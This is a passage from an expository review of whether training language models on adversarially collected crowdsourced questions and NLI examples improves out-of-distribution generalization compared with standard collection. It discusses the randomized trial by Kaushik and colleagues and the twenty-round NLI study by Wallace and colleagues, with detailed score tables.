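# Adversarial versus standard crowdsourced training data: controlled comparisons of out-of-distribution generalization

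## Adversarial and standard data collection, and what a fair comparison holds fixed

In adversarial data collection, crowdworkers write training and test examples for language models while a trained model answers each one live. The workers are usually people who do small paid tasks on a marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. They earn a bonus when the model gets an example wrong, or can only submit the ones it gets wrong. In standard collection, the same sort of worker writes the same sort of example without seeing any model's output. Adversarial collection yields harder tests, largely because it favors examples that a model gets wrong. A separate question is whether a model trained on such examples also does better on text from other sources than a model trained on standard ones.

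### Two tasks and their scores

Most of the experiments use extractive question answering or natural language inference. In extractive question answering, a model receives a passage and a question and must pick out the stretch of the passage that answers the question. The best-known such dataset is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*; Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Crowdworkers wrote its 107,785 questions about Wikipedia articles. For example, one passage explains that precipitation falls under gravity. The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity".

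Researchers score such answers in two ways. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit. It treats both answers as unordered bags of words and combines precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer):

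F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts, and the score for a dataset is the average over its questions.

Suppose a model answers the precipitation question with "atmospheric water vapor that falls under gravity". One of its seven words is in the reference, so precision is 1/7, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.25. On another question the reference is "New York" and the model answers "New York City", so precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.80. Neither answer is an exact match, so over the two questions the model has an EM of 0 and an F1 of 52.5 on a 100-point scale. A gap in "points" between two models is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which score it refers to.

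In natural language inference (NLI), a model judges whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely true given a premise (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). One premise in SNLI, the Stanford NLI corpus, is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." A worker wrote three hypotheses for it. "There are at least three people on a loading dock" is entailed. The hypothesis that the woman sells the sticks to provide for her family is neutral. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" is a contradiction. Models are scored by accuracy.

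### Annotation artifacts

A model can learn to use the word "not" in that contradiction as a clue. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. If the hypotheses contained no such clues, the classifier would do no better than always guessing the most common label. On SNLI it reached 67.0% accuracy, compared with 34.3% for that baseline. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it reached about 53%, compared with about 35%.

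The hypothesis-only classifier was picking up habits of the people who wrote the data, which Gururangan and colleagues call annotation artifacts. Workers in a hurry tend to use "nobody" or "no" to write a contradiction, add a purpose or cause to write a neutral hypothesis, and replace a specific word with a generic one to write an entailment. Some of these habits probably come from the worker instructions, whose only example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors". Full NLI models seem to rely on the same clues. The best of the three tested scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. Some of that 20.7-point gap may be because the remaining examples are harder for other reasons.

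Hypothesis-only prediction is still a routine check on new datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an NLI dataset on Southeast Asian culture, reports scores of 21% to 29% without the premise, below the 33.3% of random guessing. Having a language model write the examples does not by itself prevent a classifier from predicting labels from the hypothesis alone. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses reached 72% on SNLI and 88% on examples written by GPT-4. Question answering also has shortcuts, such as looking for the sentence that shares the most words with the question, or answering "who" with the nearest person's name.

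### An adversarial session and its standard twin

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran adversarial and standard sessions side by side. In the adversarial sessions, each worker saw the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and wrote five questions about them. After writing each question, the worker highlighted the answer in the passage. A pretrained language model fine-tuned for the task, either BERT or ELECTRA, then predicted its own answer. If the F1 between the two answers was below 40%, the worker had fooled the model.

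Workers earn $0.75 for the five questions, plus $0.15 for each one that fools the model, so a worker who fools it every time doubles their pay. A different group of workers later checks about a fifth of the questions to see whether the passage answers them and whether the highlighted answer is right. If 20% or more of a worker's checked questions fail, the researchers throw out everything that worker wrote.

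Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) chose the 40% threshold in *Beat the AI* so that "New York City" for "New York" would still count as correct. The long-winded precipitation answer, at 25%, would count as a miss, so a "fooling example" can be a question for which the model's answer contained the right word. In *Beat the AI*, workers kept trying until the model's answer counted as a miss, and only the questions that fooled the model entered the dataset. Kaushik and colleagues also kept the questions that didn't fool the model.

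For NLI the steps are much the same. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each worker a passage and a target label. The worker wrote a hypothesis to fit the label, saw the probability the model assigned to each label, and tried again if the model was right, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. The researchers also retrained the model between rounds, which makes the collection dynamic, whereas static collection uses the same model throughout.

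Validation is important here because a worker can also "fool" a model by giving an example the wrong label. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of examples, but other people confirmed that the model was wrong on only 18.3% of all examples. In the second round, the figures were 16.6% and 8.1%, so about half of the model's apparent errors were not confirmed.

In the trial by Kaushik and colleagues, the standard session used the same passages, the same base pay and nearly the same instructions as the adversarial session, but had no model and no bonus. Standard collection can still produce hard questions. The SQuAD interface encouraged workers to ask them in their own words and disabled copy and paste. Bartolo and colleagues describe SQuAD as a limiting case of their own method, in which the model always fails and every question is accepted.

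Researchers hoped that adversarial collection would stop models from learning shortcuts. Suppose a model predicts contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains "not". A worker who notices this can fool the model by writing an entailed hypothesis with "not" in it. Once the training set holds enough of these examples, "not" no longer predicts the label, and training stops rewarding the shortcut. Nie and colleagues argue roughly that people can exploit a bias to fool the model while it exists, and that their examples are useful for training until the bias is gone. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) present the web platform on which later trials ran, and hope for a "virtuous cycle" in which fooling examples train stronger models and people must then find new weaknesses to fool them. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that the mistakes workers find easiest to provoke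 in one model resemble the mistakes that matter on other text.

### Why two published datasets cannot settle the matter

An obvious test is to train one model on a standard dataset and another on an adversarial one, then compare them on a third. SQuAD and the *Beat the AI* data differ in much more than the model in the loop, even though Bartolo and colleagues based their protocol on SQuAD's.

| | SQuAD | *Beat the AI* |
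|---|---|---|
| Year of the paper | 2016 | 2020 |
| Workers' countries | US, Canada | US, Canada, UK |
| Screening | 97% approval rate, 1,000 earlier tasks | Over 98% approval rate, 1,000 earlier tasks, a qualification exercise that the researchers reviewed by hand |
| Pay | $9 an hour | $2.00 per task of up to five winning questions, or about $10 to $13 an hour at the average speeds |
| Training passages | 18,891 | About 2,500 for each model in the loop |
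| Training questions | 87,599 | 10,000 for each model in the loop |

A difference in any row could produce a gap between the two trained models. Dataset size is the obvious one, and researchers can equalize it by discarding questions. Differences in the crowdworkers and the passages are harder to control, and both can have large effects.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested models on examples from writers who had contributed nothing to the training set. On OpenBookQA, a science question dataset written by 84 workers, accuracy was up to 23 points lower than with a random split. In a further test on the most prolific writers, moving a small share of a writer's examples into the training set raised accuracy on that writer's remaining examples by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that the drop came from differences in writing style and not simply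 from harder questions. The same change did little on MultiNLI, where 380 workers had written over 400,000 examples, so the problem seems worst when there are few workers and little data, as in a lot of adversarial collection.

Nie and colleagues looked for the same effect by reserving some workers for the test set. They called the differences negligible, but one was four points, about the size of the effects disputed in this literature. A RoBERTa model (a stronger relative of BERT) trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI scored about the same on the reserved workers' examples as on the whole test set, 31.4% against 31.1%. Adding the new adversarial data and a fact-checking dataset to the training data raised these scores to 49.7% on the reserved workers' examples and 53.7% on the whole test set.

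Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, repeated the SQuAD procedure almost exactly and changed only the source of the passages. Across more than 100 existing models, average F1 fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. People answering the same questions lost at most 3.0 points. Miller and colleagues also argue that published question-answering datasets differ in who the workers were, what interface they used, how they wrote the questions and where the text came from, and that these differences confound comparisons.

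Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned 741 question writers to write against BERT, against ELECTRA or against no model, so differences in workers' skill, patience and verbal habits can't systematically favour one group. All three groups drew on the same pool of 10,000 passages during the same project. Apart from chance, any difference between the groups' results therefore reflects the adversarial set-up as a whole. The trial can't separate the effect of seeing a model from the effect of being paid a bonus to beat it.

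Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) took related precautions in NLI in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. They barred workers from joining more than one group, which keeps tricks learned against a model out of the standard data. This rule alone does not make the groups alike in the way that random assignment does. They also collected all the data in parallel at the same time of day, because the quality of crowd work can vary with the hour.

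### Equal workers, equal examples or equal money

Even in a randomized trial, researchers have to choose what else to equalize, and Kaushik and colleagues chose the number of examples. For each passage, they counted the questions that had fooled the model and drew the same number at random from the standard questions. The two training sets therefore matched in total size and in questions per passage, but not in cost. The pay scale gave writers $0.30 for a question that fooled the model and $0.15 for a standard one, so the adversarial set cost more even before counting failed attempts. The standard group had also written far more questions than the comparison used.

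"The number of examples" can mean the number collected or the number left after the labels are checked. Wallace and colleagues collected 11,000 hypotheses in each of three groups, but after other workers checked the labels, 7,684 remained from the group with no model and 6,911 from the group with a dynamic model. Nie and colleagues matched their adversarial data to SNLI and MultiNLI only in size, and left the trade-off in cost and time to future work. The workers, passages and pay all differed.

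The choice of what to hold fixed can reverse the result. If one adversarial example improves a model as much as one and a half standard examples but costs twice as much, the adversarial set wins when both sets have the same number of examples, and the standard set wins when both have the same budget. If the researchers instead randomize workers and give everyone the same number of hours, the outcome also depends on how fast people can write questions that the model gets wrong. A researcher who wants to know whether adversarial examples carry more information should equalize the number of examples, while someone with a fixed budget for data should equalize spending. Random assignment of workers is useful in both cases because it makes it less likely that one group had better writers.

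### Kinds of test set

The choice of test set matters as much, and in the 2021 trial, whether adversarial or standard data did better usually depended on it. The easiest test uses held-out examples collected the same way as the training data. This favors models trained on matching data and gives little evidence of how they will perform on other text.

Adversarial test sets from other projects are a step further away. They include the three *Beat the AI* sets, which workers wrote against three different models, and DROP, a reading dataset heavy on numerical reasoning, whose workers could submit only questions that a model got wrong. Scores on such sets need careful interpretation. The model in the loop fails the examples chosen for fooling it by design, and the BERT model that Nie and colleagues used in their first round scored 0.0% on that round's test set. A model trained on adversarial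 data may also do well on these sets because it has adapted to the kind of question people write when they are trying to fool a model.

Test sets written without a model in the loop come closest to what most people mean by generalization. For question answering, the usual source is a competition described in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019), which converted 18 datasets to a single format. The questions come from Google search logs, Jeopardy!, biomedical experts and English exams for Chinese students, among other sources. One of the 18 datasets, DROP, was collected adversarially, so an average over these sets can include adversarial data. For NLI, Wallace and colleagues had researchers write 1,000 examples with no model in the loop, then dropped 21 because too few crowdworkers agreed with their labels.

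A diagnostic set tests whether a model relies on one named shortcut. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, the main diagnostic set for NLI, whose examples are generated from templates. HANS targets three related rules of thumb, the broadest of which is that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", but a model that follows the rule will predict that it does. Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage the rule, since 2,158 of its training examples support it and only 261 contradict it. The four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MultiNLI were nearly always right on HANS examples where the rules give the correct label. Where the rules fail, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. HANS is therefore a fairly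 direct test of whether new training data has weakened a particular shortcut, but a model can improve on it without getting any better at ordinary text.

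## The randomized trial in question answering

Kaushik and colleagues tested their models on held-out questions from the trial, earlier adversarial test sets and question-answering datasets from many other sources. They fairly summarize the results as showing that adversarial training data usually helped on other adversarial test sets and usually hurt on the rest, but the size of the harm depends heavily on which adversarial questions are used for training. For RoBERTa, the strongest model they trained, training on questions that had fooled BERT lowered exact match by about six points compared with training on standard questions, averaged over 12 outside test sets. Training on a random sample of the questions the same workers wrote lowered it by about one point.

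### Writers, passages and models

The researchers started from Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches paired with Wikipedia passages that answer them. They kept 23,100 question-answer pairs whose passage was the first 100 words of an article, and fine-tuned the two models in the loop, BERT and ELECTRA, on those pairs. On held-out searches of the same kind, BERT reached an EM of 73.1 and ELECTRA 74.2.

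The researchers drew the trial's 10,000 passages at random from that training data. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups, one writing against BERT, one against ELECTRA and one against no model. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions on the passages. All the writers lived in the United States, had finished at least 1,000 earlier tasks with an approval rate above 98%, and went through an introduction to the platform before they began.

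The models in the loop were rather easy to fool because of their training data. Both had trained on these passages, but only with search queries, which people type into Google without having read the passage that answers them. Crowdworkers write their questions with the passage on the screen. On standard questions, whose writers weren't trying to fool a model, BERT's EM was 32.5, less than half its score on search queries. That figure probably exaggerates BERT's weakness on such questions a little, because the test used only passages on which adversarial workers had fooled BERT at least once. Still, BERT already failed fairly often on ordinary crowd-written questions, so the trial provides little evidence about collecting data against a model that is hard to fool.

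### Matching the training sets

For each model in the loop, the researchers built three smaller training sets and matched them passage by passage, instead of training on all 50,000 questions from each group.

Suppose a worker writes five questions about a passage on a lighthouse, and BERT gets three of them wrong. The fooling set includes those three questions. The random adversarial set includes three of the worker's five questions, chosen at random whether or not BERT got them wrong. The standard set includes three questions chosen at random from the five that the no-model group wrote about the same passage. If BERT answers all five of the adversarial worker's questions correctly, the passage is dropped from all three sets.

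For BERT, this procedure gave three training sets of 11,330 questions each, drawn from the same 3,412 passages, plus validation and test sets of 1,130 questions each. For ELECTRA, it gave three training sets of 14,556 questions each from 3,925 passages. The two comparisons use different standard sets because their passages and values of k differ. Within each comparison, the training sets are the same size and cover the same articles.

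Comparing the fooling set only with the standard set would mix two effects. Adversarial workers write differently because they are trying to fool a model, and the researchers then keep only the questions that succeeded. The random adversarial set helps to separate these effects because its writers were also trying to fool BERT, but its questions did not have to succeed. The gap between this set and the standard set therefore measures the effect of writing against a model for a bonus, and the gap between this set and the fooling set measures the effect of discarding every question that BERT answered correctly.

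The separation is only partial, though, because the random set also includes questions that fooled BERT. The published counts give 11,330 training questions from 3,412 passages, or 3.3 per passage on average. If BERT got k of a passage's five questions wrong, a question drawn at random from those five fooled it with probability k/5. When k is 5, the fooling set and the random set hold the same five questions from that passage. When k is 4, a random draw of four includes at least three fooling questions. Passages with a high k also contribute the most questions, so the share of fooling questions in the random set should be at least 3.3/5, or about 66%.

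About two-thirds of the questions in the "random" set fooled BERT, a much higher share than among all the questions the group wrote. The training, validation and test sets together hold 13,590 questions that fooled BERT, about 27% of the roughly 50,000 the group produced. The "random" set is thus random within a passage but leans heavily towards passages and workers with many successes. Drawing the same number of questions from every passage would have given a better sample of adversarial writing. The test of success compares the "random" set with one made up entirely of questions that fooled BERT, so any gap between them probably understates the effect of keeping only those questions.

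The original BERT model's scores are another reason for care, because they suggest that trying to fool the model changed the average difficulty of the questions rather little. BERT scored 0.0 EM on the fooling test set, by construction. It scored 29.6 on the random adversarial test set and 32.5 on the standard test set, a gap of only about three points between questions from people paid to beat BERT and questions on the same passages from people who had never seen it. The matching should, if anything, have widened this gap, because it favored passages where the adversarial worker had done well.

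### Held-out questions from the trial

Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each training set and averaged the scores. RoBERTa's results are the easiest to interpret because no worker in the trial wrote questions to fool it. With BERT, the effect of the adversarial data is mixed with the effect of training a model on questions chosen because that same model had failed them.

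The table gives RoBERTa's EM on the three test sets from the BERT comparison and on held-out searches from the original data.

| Training data | Fooling test | Random adversarial test | Standard test | Original searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original searches (23,100) | 7.3 | 28.6 | 32.7 | 73.5 |
| Standard (11,330) | 42.9 | 67.0 | 74.4 | 51.0 |
| Random adversarial (11,330) | 48.0 | 70.3 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
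| Fooling (11,330) | 49.2 | 64.9 | 67.9 | 41.4 |

On each test set, the model trained on matching data scored best, as expected. On the fooling test, RoBERTa scored 7.3 when trained on searches, 42.9 when trained on standard questions, and 49.2 when trained on fooling questions. Standard questions produced 35.6 points of the 41.9-point gain, or about 85%, though nobody had written or selected them to be difficult. Most of the gain therefore came from training on questions that crowdworkers wrote with the passage in front of them.

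Training on the fooling set also produced lower scores than training on the random adversarial set on three of the four tests, with a gap of 9.2 points on original searches. On the fourth, the fooling test, it produced a score 1.2 points higher. BERT, however, scored lower on the fooling test after training on fooling questions (34.4) than after training on the random adversarial set (37.7). After training on standard questions, it scored 33.6.

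### Earlier adversarial test sets

Adversarial questions from another project provide a fairer test of whether adversarial data helps with hard questions. Bartolo and colleagues had published three sets of such questions, written to fool BiDAF (an older and weaker reading model), BERT and RoBERTa. Their workers asked about different passages, and the models they tried to fool had been trained on SQuAD.

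RoBERTa trained on the fooling set beat RoBERTa trained on standard questions by 6.3 EM points on the questions written against BiDAF, 10.2 on those written against BERT and 9.1 on those written against RoBERTa. These differences are large, but the scores are low. On the questions written against RoBERTa, for example, the two models scored 21.9 and 12.8. The paper's text gives slightly different gains, which match the table's figures for models that also trained on the original searches.

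The gains extend to questions written to fool models other than BERT, the model the workers in this comparison were trying to beat. Questions written to fool different models evidently have something in common. It could be a kind of reasoning that language models do poorly, or a style that people tend to adopt when they earn a bonus for a wrong answer from the model. Results on these test sets can't show which.

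Training on standard data gave lower scores than training on the original searches on two of the three sets: 20.0 against 26.5 on the questions written against BERT, and 12.8 against 15.7 on those written against RoBERTa. Standard data scored higher only on the BiDAF questions, with 40.0 against 37.9. The original data had twice as many examples, but a random subset of 11,300 searches still beat the standard data on the same two sets. So part of the advantage of adversarial data here is that standard crowd-written questions are poor training data for this kind of test.

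The evidence from the other models is much weaker. BERT trained on the fooling set gained 1.9 points over standard data on the questions written against RoBERTa and 0.6 on those written against BERT, but lost 5.0 on those written against BiDAF. ELECTRA trained on questions collected with ELECTRA in the loop did no better than ELECTRA trained on standard questions. Both models seem to have learned little from the questions that had fooled them. Bartolo and colleagues had suggested, about their own data, that BERT and RoBERTa might be limited in what they can learn from questions designed to fool them, and that a stronger model might learn more. RoBERTa's gains from training on questions that fooled BERT fit that suggestion, but RoBERTa also differs from BERT in its pretraining, and one pair of models is weak support for a general rule.

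### Twelve test sets from other sources

The main test of generalization used 12 datasets from the MRQA competition. Kaushik and colleagues report that BERT did significantly better on nine of them when trained on standard data than when trained on adversarial data. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, BERT scored 35.1 with standard data and 23.5 with the fooling set.

Judging by which figures the table marks as significant, the count of nine seems to include only the evaluation sets where standard data beat both the fooling set and the random adversarial set. Standard data had a higher average than the fooling set on all 12 evaluation sets, by more than ten points on seven of them (the paper's text gives six). Averaged over the 12, BERT scored 9.8 points lower with the fooling set than with standard data, and 3.0 points lower with the random adversarial set.

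Some of BERT's drop in score may come from unstable training. After training on the fooling set, its scores varied widely across the ten runs, with standard deviations of 8.2 points on one of the 12 sets and 7.6 on another. After training on standard data, the standard deviations on those two sets were 1.2 and 0.4. A few bad runs could lower BERT's average by several points. RoBERTa's standard deviations after training on the fooling set were 2.5 points or less, so its results are a better guide to the effect of the data.

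| Test set | Subject of the questions | Standard | Random adversarial | Fooling | Original searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | Biomedical research | 41.3 | 40.4 | 35.6 | 47.7 |
| DROP | Numerical reasoning over passages | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 | 37.2 |
| DuoRC | Film plots | 41.1 | 36.7 | 31.4 | 38.6 |
| RelationExtraction | Facts about people, places and things | 72.6 | 71.0 | 67.0 | 74.4 |
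| RACE | English exams | 29.5 | 31.6 | 28.2 | 33.7 |
| TextbookQA | School science | 35.6 | 29.8 | 25.4 | 36.4 |
| HotpotQA | Facts from more than one article | 52.0 | 50.7 | 46.5 | 48.1 |
| Natural Questions | Google searches | 47.9 | 48.1 | 41.6 | 55.3 |
| NewsQA | News stories | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 | 38.6 |
| SearchQA | Jeopardy! clues | 24.9 | 17.0 | 15.3 | 39.7 |
| SQuAD | Wikipedia articles | 66.4 | 65.4 | 60.0 | 61.9 |
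| TriviaQA | Trivia | 47.0 | 43.3 | 37.0 | 47.5 |
| **Mean** | | **43.9** | **42.6** | **38.0** | **46.6** |

All the figures are RoBERTa's EM scores. RoBERTa was trained on 11,330 questions for each of the three columns of new data and on 23,100 for the last column. The means weight the 12 scores equally, regardless of test set size.

Across the 12 test sets, scores for the fooling set average 5.9 points lower than those for standard data (the totals are 455.9 and 526.7). Scores for the random adversarial set total 511.6, an average of 1.3 points lower than standard data.

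These averages would be worse for adversarial data without DROP, on which RoBERTa scored 24.4 with standard data, 34.1 with the fooling set and 38.1 with the random adversarial set. DROP belongs to the MRQA collection, but it was collected adversarially, so it is effectively a fourth adversarial test set. Over the other 11 sets, the average loss is 7.3 points for the fooling set and 2.6 for the random adversarial set.

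On DROP, RoBERTa scored 13.7 points higher after training on adversarial data than on standard data. Most of this gap reflects how badly it did after training on standard questions, since training on the original searches alone gave 37.2, almost as much as the random adversarial set. The workers who wrote against BERT asked for numerical reasoning somewhat more often than the standard group, so adversarial writing may also have helped RoBERTa handle numbers. BERT showed no such gap, scoring 14.4 with the random adversarial set and 14.6 with standard data.

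On each of the other 11 sets, training on the fooling set gave lower scores than training on standard data, with losses ranging from 1.3 points on RACE to 10.2 on TextbookQA and NewsQA. The size of the loss doesn't obviously depend on whether the text comes from Wikipedia. It was 6.4 points on SQuAD, whose questions crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia passages much like those in the trial, and 5.7 on BioASQ, which has specialist vocabulary.

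The random adversarial set came much closer to standard data. It was within two points on five of the 11 evaluation sets (BioASQ, RelationExtraction, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD) and ahead by 2.1 on RACE. Most of its average loss came from SearchQA, TextbookQA, NewsQA, DuoRC and TriviaQA. The trial's passages came from Natural Questions, which Kaushik and colleagues suggest could be why adversarial and standard data performed about equally well on it. That doesn't explain the result for the fooling set, which used the same passages and was still 6.3 points behind on Natural Questions.

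ELECTRA's results on these 12 sets are weak evidence. In the preprint's tables, ELECTRA's row for the original data plus the fooling set repeats nearly all of BERT's figures, and its row for the original data plus standard questions repeats several of them. Elsewhere, one cell lists an F1 of 60.7 and an EM of 29.0 for ELECTRA on TriviaQA, while F1 in the neighboring rows is only about ten points above EM. The paper reports similar trends across models, but the evidence for this comes from BERT and RoBERTa.

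### Trying to fool the model and succeeding

Kaushik and colleagues noticed that models trained on the random adversarial sets usually did better than models trained on the fooling sets, both on the earlier adversarial questions and on the MRQA sets. They concluded that the adversarial process explains their results better than success in fooling the model does. Splitting the gap into its two parts suggests that their conclusion holds for the gains but mostly not for the losses.

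| Change in mean EM | Three earlier adversarial sets | Twelve MRQA sets |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa: from standard to random adversarial | +9.3 | −1.3 |
| RoBERTa: from random adversarial to fooling | −0.7 | −4.6 |
| BERT: from standard to random adversarial | +1.7 | −3.0 |
| BERT: from random adversarial to fooling | −2.6 | −6.7 |

RoBERTa's whole gain on adversarial test sets comes from training on questions written by people who were trying to fool BERT. Discarding the questions that didn't fool it adds nothing. On the MRQA sets, switching to adversarial writers lowers RoBERTa's score by 1.3 points, and discarding their failed questions lowers it by another 4.6, nearly four-fifths of the total loss. For BERT, discarding those questions accounts for about two-thirds of the loss.

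This result is striking because the random adversarial and fooling sets have so much in common. About two-thirds of the questions in the random set had also fooled BERT, and replacing the remaining third with more fooling questions lowered RoBERTa's average by 4.6 points.

This result has a few plausible explanations. The questions that BERT got right include many ordinary ones about names and dates, which are also common in the MRQA sets, so removing them makes the training data less representative of what people ask. The filter is also more likely to keep questions whose marked answer is wrong, because a model that answers them correctly counts as fooled. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, so some of these errors probably remained. The trial doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

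The trial also leaves open how well a representative sample of adversarial writing would do, because nobody trained a model on one. If a training set in which about 66% of the questions fooled the model is 1.3 points behind standard data, a set with the group's natural rate of about 27% might match standard data or even beat it. The trial does show that collecting questions against a model and keeping only those that fool it are separate decisions, and that the second did more harm to performance on ordinary test sets. This finding applies directly to *Beat the AI*, which kept only questions that fooled the model.

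### Was the new data better than the old?

Judging whether the new adversarial or standard questions were worth collecting requires comparing them with the data the researchers already had, not just with each other. Trained on the 23,100 original searches alone, RoBERTa averaged 46.6 over the 12 MRQA sets, which is 2.7 points more than with the standard questions, 4.0 more than with the random adversarial set and 8.6 more than with the fooling set. RoBERTa also scored higher with the original data than with the fooling set on all 12 test sets, and higher than with the standard questions on eight.

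The gap is widest on SearchQA, where RoBERTa scored 39.7 after training on search queries and between 15.3 and 24.9 after training on any one of the new datasets. SearchQA's questions are Jeopardy! clues, which look very little like questions people write while reading a 100-word passage.

The original data had about twice as many examples, which accounts for a good part of its lead. The researchers also trained RoBERTa on a subset of the original search questions that was the same size as the new sets. This subset gave nearly the same average as the standard data, 44.3 compared with 43.9, and the standard data did better on seven of the 12 test sets. Training on the fooling set still gave lower scores on every test set, although the gap was only a tenth of a point on HotpotQA and SQuAD.

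The new data looks far more useful with BERT, which averaged 20.2 on the 12 sets after training on the original searches, 33.2 with standard questions, 30.2 with the random adversarial set and 23.4 with the fooling set. Kaushik and colleagues mention earlier work that attributes RoBERTa's better performance on unfamiliar data to its larger and more varied pretraining text. A model that already handles many kinds of question may have less to gain from another 11,000. Whether the new crowd-written data helped at all thus depended on the model, but both BERT and RoBERTa did best with standard questions, second best with the random adversarial set and worst with the fooling set.

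### Adding the new questions to the old data

Kaushik and colleagues also tested augmentation by adding each new set of 11,330 examples to the 23,100 original searches, for a total of about 34,400. This is more realistic than training on the new examples alone, since developers would seldom discard good existing data. RoBERTa's mean EM was as follows.

| Training data | Three earlier adversarial sets | Twelve MRQA sets | Held-out original searches |
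|---|---|---|---|
| Original searches | 26.7 | 46.6 | 73.5 |
| Original + standard | 28.7 | 47.7 | 73.0 |
| Original + random adversarial | 37.0 | 47.0 | 72.8 |
| Original + fooling | 36.9 | 42.2 | 72.6 |

Adding the random adversarial set instead of standard questions now lowers RoBERTa's score on the MRQA sets by 0.7 points, about half the earlier gap, and raises its score on the three adversarial sets by 8.3 points. Compared with training on the original data alone, adding the adversarial set raises the MRQA average by about half a point, so RoBERTa got much better at adversarial questions without getting worse on average at the others. The adversarial set may well be the better choice for a system whose users are expected to ask awkward questions.

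DROP accounts for the entire half-point rise in the average. Its score jumped from 37.2 to 46.5, and without it the average falls by 0.4. Compared with training on the original data alone, adding the random adversarial set raised the score on HotpotQA by 5.1 points but lowered it by 9.1 on SearchQA and 6.8 on RelationExtraction. Adding standard questions also lowered the scores on SearchQA and RelationExtraction, by 3.7 and 3.5 points, so part of the drop comes from mixing in crowd-written questions of any kind.

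Adding the random adversarial set gave significantly higher EM than adding standard questions on BioASQ and DROP, and significantly lower EM on seven other datasets. The remaining three showed no significant difference. These tests compare repeated training runs on the same questions, so they don't measure how the result would change with a new group of writers. Several of the seven gaps are also small, including 1.1 points on both DuoRC and Natural Questions and 1.3 on both SQuAD and TriviaQA.

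Adding the fooling set is much harder to justify. It brought almost exactly the same gain on adversarial questions as the random adversarial set, but it lowered the MRQA average by 4.4 points compared with adding no new data. RoBERTa did worse on ten of the 12 sets with the 11,330 extra examples than without them. The score on the held-out searches fell by less than a point, so a team that tracked only its original test set and a few adversarial ones would have concluded that the new data was a clear success.

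BERT shows the same order on SearchQA, which the paper singles out. Its EM was 11.3 when trained on the original searches alone, 13.6 after adding standard questions, 11.2 after adding the random adversarial set, and 8.7 after adding the fooling set.

*Models in the Loop* (2021), a later comparison that builds on this trial, was more favorable to adversarial collection. It found considerably higher combined performance across its test settings, but slightly lower performance on standard questions. It suggests that more data, or a mix with non-adversarial data, might reduce this loss. The RoBERTa results support mixing, provided that the adversarial part includes the questions the model answered correctly.

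## Twenty parallel rounds of collection in natural language inference

The question-answering trial collected its data once, against fixed models. Supporters of adversarial collection can reasonably object that the model is supposed to be retrained as data comes in. If workers discover that a fixed model can't count, they can keep writing counting examples. Retraining the model every few hundred examples should force them to look for new weaknesses, and after enough rounds the data might cover most of what the task requires.

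Nie and colleagues suggested that their method could run as a "never-ending learning scenario". Meta AI (2020), presenting the same dataset, said that a model that has learned a bias could be corrected simply by collecting another round of examples. But Nie and colleagues stopped after three rounds, and they had no group of workers writing examples without a model at the same time.

Wallace and colleagues ran 20 rounds with three groups: a standard group, a group with a fixed model, and a dynamic group whose model kept improving. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, knew of no study with more rounds. In the main result, the model trained on the dynamic group's data after 20 rounds made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on standard data, on a test set about the same ten paragraphs that the workers had written about. On two established test sets with other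 premises, the source of the training data made no visible difference.

### Ten paragraphs, three groups

All the data concerns ten premise paragraphs. Workers wrote hypotheses about them in three groups:

- The standard group saw no model.
- The static group wrote against a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout.
- The dynamic group wrote against a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round.

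Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round, or 11,000 in total. These covered very few paragraphs, so each paragraph had about 55 hypotheses per group in each round and 1,100 by the end. The trial by Kaushik and colleagues covered thousands of passages, but each group wrote only five questions about a passage.

The static group is valuable because comparing only the standard and dynamic groups would mix the effect of having a model to fool with the effect of improving that model. The static group had a model to fool, but it was as easy to fool in round 20 as in round 1. Any advantage of the dynamic data over the static data should therefore come from the retraining.

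All three groups used the same premise paragraphs, so the paragraphs can't explain a difference between the groups. The workers are less well controlled. Wallace and colleagues barred workers from joining more than one group and gave each worker a random premise, but they don't say that they assigned workers to groups at random. If workers could choose between the tasks, those who enjoy fooling a model may have ended up in the adversarial groups, and they may also be better writers. The results contain no particular evidence of this, but differences between the workers could explain part of any gap between the groups.

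### Label checks and retraining

About 70% of the standard group's hypotheses passed the label checks, compared with 63% of the dynamic group's. This made the standard training set about 11% larger, so the dynamic group's better result can't be due to more data.

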